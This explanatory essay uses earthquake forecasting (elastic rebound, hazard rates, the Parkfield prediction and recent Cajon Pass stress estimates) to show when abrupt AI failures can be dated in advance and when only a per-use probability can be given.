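# Forecasting the timing of abrupt AI failures: lessons from earthquake science

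## Timing forecasts and hazard rates

An earthquake happens when two blocks of the Earth's crust, held together by friction along a fault, suddenly slip past each other. The slow drift of tectonic plates builds up stress on the fault over decades or centuries, and the slip releases much of it within seconds or minutes. Scientists can often tell where large earthquakes will strike and roughly how frequently, but not when. The US Geological Survey (USGS) states that no scientist has ever predicted a major earthquake. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting's *Operational Earthquake Forecasting* (2011), a report for the Italian government after the deadly L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, concludes that nobody can reliably predict large earthquakes in a particular region on time scales shorter than decades. Measuring the stress on a fault doesn't solve this problem. In 2026, researchers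 estimated that stress on parts of California's San Andreas Fault was at its highest in 1,000 years, but a scientist quoted in The News International's *San Andreas Fault stress hits 1,000-year high* (2026) says this is "not a prediction of when an earthquake will happen".

AI systems can change or fail abruptly, sometimes after a long, measurable build-up. A language model (a program that learns to produce text from examples) can lack an ability for most of its training and then acquire it quickly. A drone can fly steadily until it tumbles. An AI agent, a model that works through a task in many steps on its own, can do well for hours and then ruin the job with one mistake. Forecasters need to work out which of these events they can date in advance and for which, as with earthquakes, they can give only a probability per year or per use.

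### Elastic rebound

The idea that built-up stress should indicate when an earthquake is due comes from the San Francisco earthquake of 1906. Surveyors had set markers across the San Andreas Fault between 1851 and 1865 and remeasured them in 1892, and a commission measured them again after the earthquake. According to SERC's *The History of Elastic Rebound Theory*, the scientist H. F. Reid saw that the line of markers had already bent by 1892: the ground had not moved at the fault but had shifted by a couple of metres several kilometres away. In 1906 the two sides jumped about four metres relative to each other. Reid inferred that the rock had stored strain for a long time and then sprung back, much like the stretched rubber band to which USGS compares it.

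In the *elastic rebound theory* that grew out of this, the blocks on either side of a fault move steadily while friction locks the fault. Stress on the fault builds until it reaches the fault's strength. The fault then slips, the stress drops to nearly zero, the fault locks again, and the cycle repeats.

If every earthquake cycle were the same, the time between earthquakes would be the slip in each one divided by the rate at which the blocks on either side of the fault move past each other. A fault that slips four metres in each earthquake, between blocks that move four centimetres a year, would break once a century. *A Physically-Based Earthquake Recurrence Model for Estimation of Long-Term Earthquake Probabilities* (Ellsworth, Matthews and colleagues, 1999) quotes Reid, who reasoned similarly in 1910 that the strain behind the 1906 earthquake had probably taken 100 years to accumulate,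 so the next important one on that stretch was probably a very long way off. Real cycles vary because one rupture may release only part of the stress, another may break a longer stretch of fault, and earthquakes on neighbouring faults add stress or take it away.

### Terms

A *timing forecast* states in advance that an event will happen within a specified window that is short compared with the usual wait for it. For example, "This model will first pass the medical licensing exam between March and May" is a timing forecast if such milestones usually take years. The window must be short because forecasts with long windows can succeed without skill. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting points out that anyone can predict an earthquake above magnitude 4 somewhere in Italy within a year and almost always be right, because the ordinary rate of such earthquakes makes one nearly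 certain.

A *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that the event happens next, given that it has not happened yet. The unit need not be a year. For a chatbot it could be a single query, and for an agent it could be a stretch of the task. A *hazard-rate statement* gives such a rate, or a probability over a period, and no date. USGS's *What is the difference between earthquake early warning, earthquake forecasts, earthquake probabilities* contains a real one: a 60% chance of a magnitude 6.7 earthquake in the Los Angeles area within 30 years. (Seismologists usually say "prediction" for a dated claim and "forecast" for a probability. A timing forecast is close to their "prediction", except that it may come with a probability below 100%.)

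An invented example illustrates the remaining terms. A company runs a customer-service chatbot with a rule against promising refunds, but in very long conversations the chatbot eventually promises one.

*Stress* is a measurable quantity that grows before an abrupt event and makes it more likely. Here it might be the number of words in the conversation so far. On a fault, stress is a physical force on rock, but in AI it is always a stand-in chosen by an analyst, who may choose badly. For example, the number of complaints may be what weakens the model's adherence to the rule, while the word count merely rises along with it. The *loading rate* is how fast the stress grows, say 10,000 words an hour. The *threshold* is the level of stress at which the event happens. People usually know it only as a range, and the company's tests might put it between 60,000 and 90,000 words. The *trigger* is the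 small immediate cause, such as one pleading message that would have had no effect an hour earlier.

A *precursor* is a signal that appears before the event and is absent when no event follows. Repetition would be a precursor if the chatbot began to repeat itself shortly before it broke the rule and never did so in conversations that ended well. The second condition is hard to meet. According to USGS, most reputed signs of a coming earthquake, such as swarms of small earthquakes, radon in well water and odd animal behaviour, frequently appear with no earthquake afterwards. An engineer who sets an alarm to go off when the chatbot repeats itself gains some *lead time*, the time between the alarm and the event, but also gets *false alarms*, which are alarms that no event follows.

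Forecasting an event is different from detecting one that has already begun. Earthquake early warning systems detect a rupture after it starts and alert people before the shaking reaches them. This gives people seconds to tens of seconds, enough to stop a train or get under a table, but it does not forecast the earthquake. Similarly, a program that blocks a prohibited refund promise in a chatbot's half-finished reply detects a failure already under way. It may prevent all of the harm, but it gives no information about when the chatbot will next break a rule. The distinction depends on what counts as the event. For someone 100 kilometres from the fault, an early warning does forecast the shaking at their house, so a claim about lead time means little unless it specifies which event is being forecast.

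### Hazard functions

Let t be the time since the last event, or since the system started running. Write f(t) for the probability density of the waiting time, so that f(t) multiplied by a short interval gives the chance that the event falls in that interval. Write S(t) for the survivor function, the chance that no event has happened by time t, which is the area under f from t onwards. The hazard is then

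h(t) = f(t) / S(t).

USGS's *Calculating Earthquake Probabilities for the SFBR* (the San Francisco Bay region) describes the hazard rate as "the chance that anything surviving to time t will fail immediately". It equals the failure density f(t) divided by S(t), the probability of surviving to time t. Few people die at 105 because few live that long, so f is tiny at that age, but the hazard for those who reach it is very high.

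The simplest case is a constant hazard, where h is the same at every t. Then

S(t) = exp(−ht).

If an event comes once per 100 years on average, then h = 0.01 per year, and the chance of at least one event in the next 30 years is 1 − exp(−0.3), or 26%. The chance is below 30% because some 30-year periods contain more than one event. Under this model, an earthquake is as likely on the day after the last one as on a day two centuries later. After T years without an event, the chance of another 30 without one is S(T + 30)/S(T), which equals exp(−0.3) for any T.

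Alarms don't help in such a world. If a forecaster declares an alarm in one year out of ten, by whatever method, the alarms will catch about one event in ten, and nearly all of them will be false. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting argues more broadly that when the probability of an event always stays low, any rule for turning it into alarms will either miss most events or raise mostly false alarms.

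Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, finds that a constant hazard also fits the failures of AI agents on a set of research-engineering tasks fairly well, provided that t is the time a human would need for the task rather than elapsed time.

To let the hazard change with time, statisticians often use the Weibull distribution, which has a scale b and a shape k:

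S(t) = exp(−(t/b)^k).

The hazard is constant when k = 1. It rises over time when k is above 1, as it does for a part that wears out, and falls when k is below 1, as it does for new software whose worst bugs show up in the first week. The table gives the chance of an event in the next 30 years for three values of k, with b set so that the average wait is 100 years in every column.

| Quiet so far | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
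|---|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 54% | 26% | 7% |
| 100 years | 18% | 26% | 42% |
| 200 years | 13% | 26% | 64% |

*Memories of the Future*, an Oregon State University textbook chapter on earthquake forecasting, illustrates the choice between a rising and a falling hazard rate with a man waiting for a late bus. Looking at the same empty street, he may think the bus grows more likely to come with every minute that passes, or he may start to suspect an accident along the route, in which case every further minute makes it less likely.

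A rising hazard can still leave the date of an event very uncertain. In the k = 2 column, after two centuries of quiet, the chance of an event in the next three decades is 64%. Narrowing the date further requires a hazard that rises much more sharply. With k at about 12, the standard deviation of the waiting time is a tenth of the average, and even then the middle 95% of events fall between years 77 and 116. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting reports that estimates for actual faults range from about that regular to the complete irregularity of a constant hazard.

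### The load-and-threshold model

The Weibull shape parameter describes how the hazard changes over time, but not why. Elastic rebound supplies a mechanism, in which stress grows from a known starting level and the event happens when the stress reaches a threshold. Without the geological details, anyone can apply the same model to an AI system.

Suppose that the loading is steady and that the threshold lies somewhere between a low and a high value. The stress passes the low value at one moment and the high value at a later one, and the event falls in between. So

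width of the window = (high − low) / loading rate.

For the chatbot, the forecast window is 30,000 words divided by 10,000 words an hour, or three hours. The chatbot will break the rule between six and nine hours into the conversation. Three hours is a large fraction of the wait of about seven and a half hours, so this is a poor timing forecast. If better tests narrowed the threshold to between 72,000 and 78,000 words, the window would shrink to 36 minutes, and the company could schedule the conversation to restart just before it.

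Faster loading improves the forecast less than the formula seems to imply. Doubling the rate to 20,000 words an hour halves the window to an hour and a half, but it also halves the wait, so the window remains the same fraction of the wait. Under steady loading, only better knowledge of the threshold (or of the present stress, since an error there has the same effect) can make a vague forecast precise enough to give a date.

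The threshold also has to stay the same from one event to the next. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting describes two ways a fault could be irregular. If the fault always breaks at the same stress but releases a different amount of stress each time, a forecaster can work out the time to the next earthquake from the size of the last slip. If it always falls back to the same low stress but breaks at a different level each time, the forecaster can work out how large the slip would be if the earthquake came today, but not when it will come.

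Many quantities in AI grow by doubling, and for them the arithmetic is kinder. If the stress doubles every D months, getting from the low value to the high value takes as many doublings as fit between the two:

width of the window = log2(high / low) × D.

Suppose a company doubles the computing power it uses for training every six months, and its engineers expect a new ability to appear at between 100 and 800 times today's level. That eightfold range is three doublings, so the timing is uncertain by 18 months. Widening the range by another factor of two would add only six months. If the company instead added 100 times today's level each year, the original range would span seven years.

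The formula assumes that the doubling time is known. The low end of the engineers' range is almost seven doublings away and the high end nearly ten, so with a doubling time of six months, the window runs from about 3.3 to 4.8 years from now. If the doubling time could be as long as seven months, the window extends to 5.6 years. Unlike an error in the threshold, an error in the doubling time shifts the forecast date more when more doublings remain.

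Triggers widen all of these windows. Suppose that an especially confusing message can make the chatbot break its rule up to 20,000 words early. With the original threshold range, the window now opens at 40,000 words and lasts five hours instead of three. With the improved range, it lasts two hours and 36 minutes instead of 36 minutes. Further testing of the threshold can't reduce it below two hours, because those two hours come from uncertainty about when the confusing message will arrive. In the extreme case, a system is always so close to its threshold that the timing of failure depends only on when triggers arrive. If they arrive at random, the hazard is constant, and measuring the stress doesn't improve the forecast. Some seismologists have proposed that the Earth's crust is in roughly this condition, so that any small rupture could grow into a great earthquake.

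Ellsworth and colleagues put the randomness in the loading. Their stress is Y(t) = rt + δW(t), where r is the loading rate, W is a random walk and δ sets the size of its steps. The earthquake comes when Y first reaches a fixed threshold Y*. The average wait is Y*/r, the same as without noise, and the standard deviation of the wait, as a fraction of that average, is δ/√(rY*). With a threshold of 100, a loading rate of 1 a year and δ = 2, earthquakes come every 100 years, give or take 20. Doubling the loading rate brings them every 50 years, give or take 7. Faster loading makes the timing more predictable, even relative to the wait, because the random walk has less time to wander. A sudden step in stress is harder to allow for. Matthews, Ellsworth and Reasenberg (2002), in *A Brownian model for recurrent earthquakes*, find that its effect depends strongly on when in the loading cycle it arrives,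 and that it fades afterwards.

Ellsworth and colleagues fitted the model to 37 series of repeating earthquakes, from tremors too small to feel up to magnitude 9.2, to see how irregular real faults are. The standard deviation of the intervals between earthquakes ranged from 11% to 93% of the average interval, and they suggest 50% as a working figure for all faults. On a fault that breaks once a century on average, 95% of the intervals would then fall between 36 and 226 years. The timing is no easier to forecast once the fault is overdue. In their model, the hazard levels off at about 2% a year soon after the average interval has passed, so after 200 years without an earthquake, the chance of one in the next 30 years is about 45%.

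The k = 2 column of the table has almost the same average and spread and gives 64%. Ellsworth and colleagues judge that earthquake records are good enough to rule out a constant hazard, but too short and uncertain to choose between different rising hazards. Their simulations show that a series of three to ten earthquakes is too short to estimate either the average wait or the spread with much confidence. From six earthquakes at Parkfield, California, USGS forecast that the next would come before January 1993, but it came in 2004.

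## The Parkfield earthquake forecast

Parkfield is a small town near the San Andreas Fault, halfway between San Francisco and Los Angeles. Northwest of the town, the two sides of the fault creep past each other and produce only small earthquakes. To the southeast, friction locks them together, and they last moved in the great earthquake of 1857. The stretch in between is 20 to 25 kilometres long and produced earthquakes of about magnitude 6 in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (Bakun and Lindh, 1985) used these dates to forecast, with 95% confidence, that the next one would come before 1993. *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (Michael and Langbein, 1993) gives the forecast magnitude as 5.5 to 6 and notes that this was the first prediction the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council had approved.

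### The missing 1934 earthquake

The six earthquakes came about 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years apart. The average interval is 21.9 years, with a standard deviation of 7.2 years. Intervals that uneven can't support a ten-year window at 95% confidence. Bakun and Lindh got that window by treating the 1934 earthquake as an exception. If it had come in 1944, the intervals before and after it would each have been about 22 years, close to the other three.

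Their physical explanation for this was a version of the load-and-threshold model. Plate motion loads the fault at a steady 2.8 centimetres a year and each earthquake releases 60 centimetres of slip, so the fault needs about 21 years to reload. In this model, an earthquake can't come late, because the fault has to break when the stress reaches a fixed threshold, but a trigger can occasionally set it off early. An early earthquake releases as much stress as any other, so the fault then starts from a lower level and takes longer to reload.

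A magnitude 5 shock may have triggered the 1934 earthquake 55 hours later. It started about three kilometres from where the main earthquake began and ruptured towards that point. Bakun and Lindh found no sign of a comparable early shock before the other earthquakes. A similar shock in 1975 did not trigger a larger earthquake, and they left open why only the 1934 shock had done so.

To get a date, they numbered the earthquakes from 1 to 6, dropped number 5 and fitted a straight line to the rest:

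date = 1836.2 + 21.7 × number.

Earthquake number 7 then falls at the start of 1988. The five remaining dates all lie within about a year and a half of the line, so the standard formula for predicting a further point gives a narrow 95% window of 1988.0 ± 5.2 years. With 1934 included, the same formula gives 1983.2 ± 16.6 years, or 1967 to 2000, which is more than three times as wide.

Savage (1993), in *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, objects that the 1934 earthquake was left out only because it did not fit the pattern of the others. He also finds a smaller mistake in the window of 1988.0 ± 5.2 years, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end even though everyone knew by 1985 that the earthquake had not come early. Putting the whole 5% at the late end makes the deadline earlier, in October 1991.

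Bakun and Lindh were more cautious in an endnote, where they wrote that the significance of the 95% interval was "extremely limited" with so few earthquakes. Another method gave a 67% chance of an earthquake by the spring of 1993, and assuming a constant hazard gave 31%. The forecast that the council approved used the 95% figure.

### Waiting with instruments

The forecast gave seismologists a reason to set up their instruments before an earthquake instead of after it. *The Earthquake Prediction Experiment at Parkfield, California* (Roeloffs and Langbein, 1994) reports that scientists were running 21 networks of instruments there to look for precursors, a denser and more varied collection than at any other prediction study in the world. They had some reason to hope for precursors, because in both 1934 and 1966 a magnitude 5.1 foreshock had come 17 minutes before the main earthquake. In 1966,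 visiting seismologists had also noticed fresh cracks along the fault 12 days before the earthquake, and an irrigation pipe across the fault had broken nine hours before it.

The scientists agreed in advance on what would count as an alarm. At the highest alarm level, they would tell California's emergency office that there was a 37% chance of the expected earthquake within 72 hours. In October 1992, a magnitude 4.7 earthquake set off that alarm, and no larger one followed. A single false alarm is weak evidence against the 37% figure, since most alarms at that level should be false. The forecast window closed on 31 December that year.

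Meanwhile, surveyors were measuring the slip deficit, the distance by which the locked part of the fault had fallen behind the plates on either side. Measuring this deficit is about as close as anyone can get to measuring the stress. Roeloffs and Langbein describe one set of calculations that put the next earthquake most probably between 1984 and 1989, and possibly as late as 1995. Another showed that the ground had regained its 1966 displacement in about 12 years, which would have made the fault ready for another earthquake by 1978. They cautioned that a full deficit was necessary but not sufficient for another such earthquake.

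The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, almost 12 years after the window closed. It had a magnitude of 6.0. Langbein, Borcherdt and colleagues (2005), in *Preliminary report on the 28 September 2004, M 6.0 Parkfield, California earthquake*, place its epicentre 11 kilometres southeast of the town, within the instrument networks. The records from before the earthquake were quiet:

- Seismometers picked up no foreshocks, not even tiny ones above magnitude 0, according to the California Integrated Seismic Network in CISN's *Comparison with the forecast*.
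- Instruments in boreholes showed no acceleration in strain or in the pressure of water in the rock, from weeks to seconds beforehand. Johnston, Borcherdt and colleagues (2006), in *Continuous borehole strain and pore pressure in the near field*, found the strain stable to about one part in 100 billion in the final seconds.
- Seven magnetometers along the fault showed nothing above background noise during the preceding month, as Johnston, Sasai and colleagues (2006), in *Seismomagnetic Effects from the Long-Awaited 28 September 2004 M 6.0 Parkfield Earthquake*, report.
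- A station near the end of the rupture recorded neither the low-frequency magnetic noise that other researchers had reported before California's Loma Prieta earthquake of 1989 nor the electric signals that others had reported before earthquakes in Greece.
- Water wells showed nothing unusual either, according to Harris and Arrowsmith (2006), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*.

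Johnston, Borcherdt and colleagues infer from the borehole records that the rupture started with a slip that covered a patch less than 30 metres across and was smaller than a magnitude 2.2 earthquake. If large earthquakes begin like this, they at first look much like the small ones that the fault produces all the time.

The fault may have slipped even though the records were quiet. Roeloffs and Langbein had calculated that the strainmeters would have missed the slip in the 1992 earthquake if it had been spread over two or three days. A later study of faint tremor, *Possible deep fault slip preceding the 2004 Parkfield earthquake*, infers that the fault did slip at depth beforehand, but finds no obvious short-term precursor.

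Knowing the stress on the fault had not helped forecast the earthquake either. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting describes two kinds of irregular fault, one that always breaks at the same stress and one that always falls back to the same stress after an earthquake. Harris and Arrowsmith explain that Parkfield fits neither. A fault of the first kind would have broken again as soon as it had made up its 1966 slip, long before 2004. A nearby earthquake in 1983 may have delayed the next one at Parkfield, but only by a few years. On a fault of the second kind, 38 years of loading should have produced an earthquake larger than magnitude 6. According to Johnston, Sasai and colleagues, the loading even seems to have sped up from 1993, yet the earthquake did not come for another 11 years.

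### What the forecast got right

Everyone agrees that the forecast got the date wrong, but they disagree about how much credit it deserves for the rest. In its first report, *Magnitude 6.0*, USGS called the event "the anticipated Parkfield earthquake". CISN notes that it broke the same section of the fault as its predecessors and was about the same size, although it ruptured northwest, whereas the 1922, 1934 and 1966 earthquakes ruptured southeast.

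Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, argue that the 2004 earthquake differed from the forecast in character as well as timing, and that the forecast was too vague to qualify as a prediction. They also argue that a simple null hypothesis with no earthquake cycle would have led people to expect such an earthquake. Kagan, Jackson and Geller (2012), in *Characteristic earthquake model, 1884*, add that published descriptions of the expected earthquake varied so widely that almost any earthquake between magnitude 5.5 and 7.5 with a rupture longer than 20 kilometres would have matched at least one of them.

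Kagan and colleagues also check whether Parkfield has more magnitude 6 earthquakes than its smaller ones would imply. In most regions, earthquakes become roughly ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude, a pattern known as the Gutenberg-Richter law. A fault that keeps repeating one characteristic earthquake should have more earthquakes of that size than the law predicts. They find no such surplus in the records from 1967 to 2005, but those records contain only one magnitude 6 earthquake, so this is a weak test.

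Whether the 2004 earthquake could have been expected without assuming a cycle depends on the rate used. At the historical rate of one per 21.9 years, a constant hazard gives a 58% chance of an earthquake in the 19 years between the forecast and 2004. The list of past earthquakes was therefore enough to get the place and rough size right, without a theory of cycles. But Kagan (1997), in *Statistical Aspects of Parkfield Earthquake Sequence and Parkfield Prediction Experiment*, had derived a much lower rate for the null hypothesis, less than 1% a year for magnitude 6 or above. That rate gives at most a 17% chance over those 19 years and implies that Parkfield should have had one or two such earthquakes between 1857 and 2004. It had about seven, though some may have fallen slightly short of magnitude 6.

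Kagan attributes the apparent regularity to selection. If earthquakes came at a constant hazard, five intervals in a row would be as even as Parkfield's first five only about once in 65 tries. (A constant hazard makes every way of dividing the total time into five intervals equally likely, so this chance is the fraction of divisions that are at least as even.) But seismologists picked Parkfield partly because it looked regular, and among 65 stretches of fault, chance alone should produce about one like it. If they had picked it at random, its regularity would be decent evidence of a cycle. The only interval that ended after they picked it lasted 38 years, longer than any of the others.

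The regularity also depends on which earthquakes one counts. Roeloffs and Langbein report that a search of historical sources turned up two smaller earthquakes, in 1877 and 1908, that may belong to the series. Including them shortens the typical interval to 13 years and doubles the spread relative to that interval.

I would not conclude from this that Parkfield is an ordinary piece of fault.

The evidence supports forecasting the place and rough size of an earthquake over a few decades. In 1988, a working group gave a magnitude 6 earthquake at Parkfield a more than 90% chance of occurring before 2018, and one occurred in 2004. This success is only weak evidence that earthquakes there recur in cycles, because a constant hazard at the historical rate would also give a 75% chance of one within 30 years.

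### An honest window from five intervals

A forecaster in 1985 could have kept all five intervals and assumed that they vary around their average along a bell curve. The window for the next interval then has to cover both the variation between intervals and the error in an average of only five. The standard formula is

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n),

where m is the average (21.9 years), s is the standard deviation (7.2 years) and n is the number of intervals. For 95% confidence, t is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96, because five intervals give only a rough estimate of the spread. The result is 21.9 ± 21.8 years. Counting from June 1966, the window opens almost at once and closes in early 2010. It is 44 years wide, twice the average wait.

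A bell curve fits waiting times poorly because they can't be negative and are sometimes very long. Applying the same formula to the logarithms of the intervals avoids this problem and gives a window of 7 to 61 years.

| Method | 95% window | Includes 2004? |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line without 1934 (Bakun and Lindh) | 1982 to 1993 | No |
| Straight line with 1934 | 1967 to 2000 | No |
| Five intervals, bell curve | 1966 to 2010 | Yes |
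| Five intervals, logarithms | 1973 to 2027 | Yes |

Both straight-line windows miss the earthquake because fitting a line means assuming that earthquakes follow a fixed schedule, so an early or late one doesn't change when later ones are due. The two interval methods instead measure time from the most recent earthquake. When the forecast appeared in August 1985, 19 years had already passed without another one. Given that gap, both interval methods give roughly an even chance of an earthquake before 1993, compared with 95% in the forecast.

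Even hundreds of intervals with the same standard deviation would have narrowed the window only to about ±14 years. But the standard deviation is itself uncertain. Under the bell-curve assumption, the five intervals are compatible with any true value from about 4 to 21 years. That range runs from a fairly regular fault to one about as irregular as a constant hazard, for which the standard deviation equals the average interval.

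Forecasts made after the window closed varied with the earthquake records used. Roeloffs and Langbein compare three estimates, as of October 1993, of the chance that the earthquake would come before 1995. The chance was 30% using the spread in intervals between earthquakes pooled from faults around the world, 15% using Parkfield's own spread, and 9% after adding the possible earthquakes of 1877 and 1908.

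The 2004 earthquake added a sixth interval. González, Gómez and Pacheco calculate in *Updating Seismic Hazard at Parkfield* that this raised the average interval to 24.6 years and the standard deviation to 9.3 years. With these values, the formula gives a window of ±25.7 years for the next earthquake, wider than the window from five intervals.

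## Stress on the southern San Andreas Fault

The locked part of the San Andreas Fault southeast of Parkfield last broke in 1857. The rupture ran for about 360 kilometres and stopped at Cajon Pass, a gap in the mountains northeast of Los Angeles where a second major fault, the San Jacinto, branches off. Gas pipelines, power lines, railways and a motorway all run through the pass. No earthquake of that size has struck the area since.

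In *Cajon Pass and the southern San Andreas Fault System*, Burkhard, Smith-Konter and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to estimate how much stress the two faults carry today. They found that stress there is at its highest in 1,000 years. They could not measure it directly because it lies kilometres underground.

### A thousand years of simulated stress

The simulation represents the crust as an elastic plate on top of a layer that flows very slowly, and steady plate motion loads the faults. Burkhard and colleagues enter the dates and lengths of past earthquakes, which geologists have reconstructed largely from trenches dug across the faults, so the simulation does not determine when a fault breaks. At each date, they reset the stress on the ruptured segments to zero. They also calculate how the rupture changes the stress on neighbouring segments, both immediately and over the following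 decades as the deeper layer relaxes.

They report the result as Coulomb stress, the stress pushing the two sides of a fault past each other minus the friction that resists it. It is measured in megapascals (MPa), and one MPa is about ten times atmospheric pressure. Stress builds at about 1.8 MPa per century north of Cajon Pass and 1.0 to 1.5 MPa south of it. They interpret the stress just before each past rupture as the segment's threshold.

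| Segment | Stress before past ruptures | Stress in 2025 | Excess over highest past value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mojave South (San Andreas, north of the pass) | 1.2–2.7 MPa | 2.8 MPa | 4% |
| North San Bernardino (San Andreas, south of the pass) | 0.4–1.6 MPa | 1.8 MPa | 13% |
| San Jacinto Bernardino (San Jacinto) | 1.2–2.9 MPa | 3.6 MPa | 24% |

Stress on all three segments is now above the range at which they broke before, but Burkhard and colleagues give no date. The geologist Dengler (2026) quotes them in *An earthquake “gateway” and what it means about earthquake risk* as writing only that "the probability of an earthquake in the near future is high".

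The stress range for Mojave South is too wide to give a date. After a full reset, the segment takes 67 years to reach 1.2 MPa and 150 years to reach 2.7 MPa. This 83-year window is more than three-quarters as long as the wait to its midpoint. The other two segments have even wider ranges relative to their midpoints.

Counting from 1857, the window ran from 1924 to 2007, so it has also closed. The simulated stress has grown slightly more slowly than 1.8 MPa per century, which moves the closing date to about 2019. Anyone who had treated the highest past value as a hard limit would have been wrong, as the forecasters at Parkfield were.

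It is not very surprising for the stress on a segment to exceed its highest past value. If each rupture's threshold is an independent draw from the same distribution, the chance that the next one will be higher than all n before it is 1/(n + 1). According to Dengler, the record since 1100 contains 12 large earthquakes, and not all of them broke every segment, so the chance is at least 1 in 13 for each segment. Once the stress has passed the top of the range, the record doesn't show how much higher it can go. Dengler also notes that the present stress on North San Bernardino is only the second highest in the simulation, so the published range isn't a strict upper limit even there.

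The simulation may be more useful for forecasting how far a rupture will spread. Six of the 12 earthquakes stopped at Cajon Pass and six broke through it. Burkhard and colleagues find that the San Andreas and San Jacinto faults appear to rupture together when the stresses on Mojave South and San Jacinto Bernardino are similar. The University of Bern's press release about the study, *Earthquake model reveals*, describes these stresses today as close enough to resemble those before past joint ruptures. A joint rupture would be far more destructive than one confined to a single fault. However, 12 earthquakes are a small sample for establishing such a rule, and the rule applies only once an earthquake has begun.

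### Two doubtful assumptions

In *Is Southern California's Cajon Pass an 'earthquake gate' ready to open?*, a commentary that Burkhard reviewed, Stein (2026) argues that the results depend on the assumptions that the record of past ruptures is right and that each earthquake releases all the stress on the segments it breaks.

Stein considers the dates in the record fairly reliable but the rupture lengths much less so. A trench gives evidence of an earthquake at one spot. To estimate how far the rupture extended, geologists look for disturbed soil layers of similar age in other trenches and link them. They could mistake two smaller earthquakes a few years apart for one large one.

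The assumed extent of a single rupture can change the stress estimates considerably. *Eos*, an earth science magazine, reports that the Mojave stretch of the San Andreas broke in 1812, after about 300 quiet years, and again in 1857. At 1.8 MPa per century, the 45 years between those earthquakes would have added only 0.8 MPa, well below 1.2 MPa, the lowest past threshold for Mojave South. But Dengler reports that the simulated stress on Mojave South just before the 1857 earthquake was almost as high as it is today, so Burkhard and colleagues apparently did not reset the stress on the whole segment in 1812. If they had used the history in *Eos*, the segment would have reached about 5.4 MPa before the 1812 earthquake, almost twice its present stress. Today's stress would then not be a record, and past thresholds would range from 0.8 to 5.4 MPa, which corresponds to waits of 45 to 300 years.

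The assumption of a complete reset is also doubtful. Stein writes that abundant evidence now contradicts both it and the opposite assumption, that a fault always breaks at the same stress. Leftover stress matters only if the amount varies between earthquakes, because a constant amount would raise today's stress and all the past thresholds equally. James Neely and colleagues built a model in which an earthquake after a long quiet period may release only part of the accumulated strain, which makes another earthquake soon afterwards more likely. *Eos* reports that their model reproduced the short gap between the 1812 and 1857 earthquakes, which earlier models had treated as less likely, but did less well on faults that break regularly.

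Even if both assumptions held, they would not yield a date, because the threshold would still vary from one earthquake to the next.

The simulated stress also adds little information beyond the time since the last large earthquake, because it is roughly that time multiplied by the rate at which stress builds up. At 1.8 MPa per century, Mojave South would have accumulated 3.0 MPa in the 168 years from 1857 to 2025, close to the simulated 2.8 MPa. EarthScope's *Southern California's earthquake gate* likewise attributes the high stress in the simulation to the long time since the last large earthquake.

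### From elapsed time to a probability

To turn elapsed time into a probability, seismologists often use the Brownian passage time distribution. Matthews and colleagues derived it from the model in which stress grows steadily, with a random walk added, until it reaches a fixed threshold. The distribution needs two numbers: the average interval μ and the relative spread α, which is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by μ. The density of the waiting time is

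f(t) = √(μ / (2πα²t³)) × exp(−(t − μ)² / (2α²μt)).

After T years without an earthquake, the chance of one in the next 30 years is 1 − S(T + 30)/S(T), where S is the survivor function of this density. The table gives this chance for a fault that averages 100 years between earthquakes. A constant hazard would give 26% in every row.

| Years since last earthquake | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
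| 0 | 0% | 1% |
| 50 | 15% | 34% |
| 100 | 83% | 46% |
| 150 | 94% | 49% |
| 200 | 96% | 49% |

With α = 0.5, the working figure that Ellsworth and colleagues suggest for all faults, the probability hardly changes after the first century. The reason becomes clear when the exponent in the density is multiplied out:

(t − μ)² / (2α²μt) = t / (2μα²) − 1/α² + μ / (2α²t).

When t is large, the last term is close to zero and the middle term is a constant, so the density falls roughly as exp(−t/(2μα²)). A constant hazard of 1/(2μα²) produces the same decline. For μ = 100 and α = 0.5, this hazard is 2% a year, which gives a 45% probability over 30 years. The table shows slightly more than 45% because the t³ under the square root adds a little to the hazard, and this addition shrinks slowly as t grows.

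The longer the fault stays quiet, the more time stress has had to build, but the fault would probably have broken by now if random variation had not kept the stress low. Somewhat after the average interval between earthquakes, these two effects nearly cancel, and the chance of an earthquake each year stays roughly constant. An "overdue" earthquake is therefore not necessarily imminent. At a 2% chance per year, the average further wait is 50 years, however long past that point the fault has been quiet.

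The hazard settles at a level that depends on the square of α. On a regular fault with α = 0.2, it settles at 12.5% a year, so being overdue is a serious warning. Matthews and colleagues show that when α is about 0.71, the hazard settles at 1/μ, the same as if earthquakes came at random. For any larger α, the hazard on a long-overdue fault is lower than the average rate.

The San Andreas near Cajon Pass may be close to that dividing line. Ellsworth and colleagues estimated an average interval of 150 years and an α of 0.71 from six earthquakes at Wrightwood. Those values give a 26% chance of an earthquake there in the 30 years from 2026. They fitted the same record with α fixed at 0.5, which shortens the average interval to 138 years and raises the chance to 38%. Six earthquakes are too few to determine which α is right.

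A better estimate of stress would help if the random walk represented actual changes in stress. But to produce an α of 0.5 on Mojave South, with a threshold in the middle of its past range, the stress would have to depart from its steady rise by about 0.9 MPa in a typical century, half of what the plates add in that time. Ellsworth and colleagues point out that strain along faults builds up much more smoothly than that. They suggest that the random walk also represents changes in the fault's strength, as crushed rock heals and water pressure shifts. Burkhard and colleagues calculate the loading in detail but do not simulate these changes, so their method does not reduce what may be the main source of uncertainty.

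California's official forecast also uses the time since the last earthquake to estimate probabilities. *Long-Term Time-Dependent Probabilities for the Third Uniform California Earthquake Rupture Forecast (UCERF3)* (Field, Biasi and colleagues) gives a 23% chance that an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or above will break part of the Mojave South section in the 30 years from 2014. If the hazard were constant over time, the chance would be about 15%, so the long quiet period raises it by only about half. The chance for the whole southern San Andreas is 53%.

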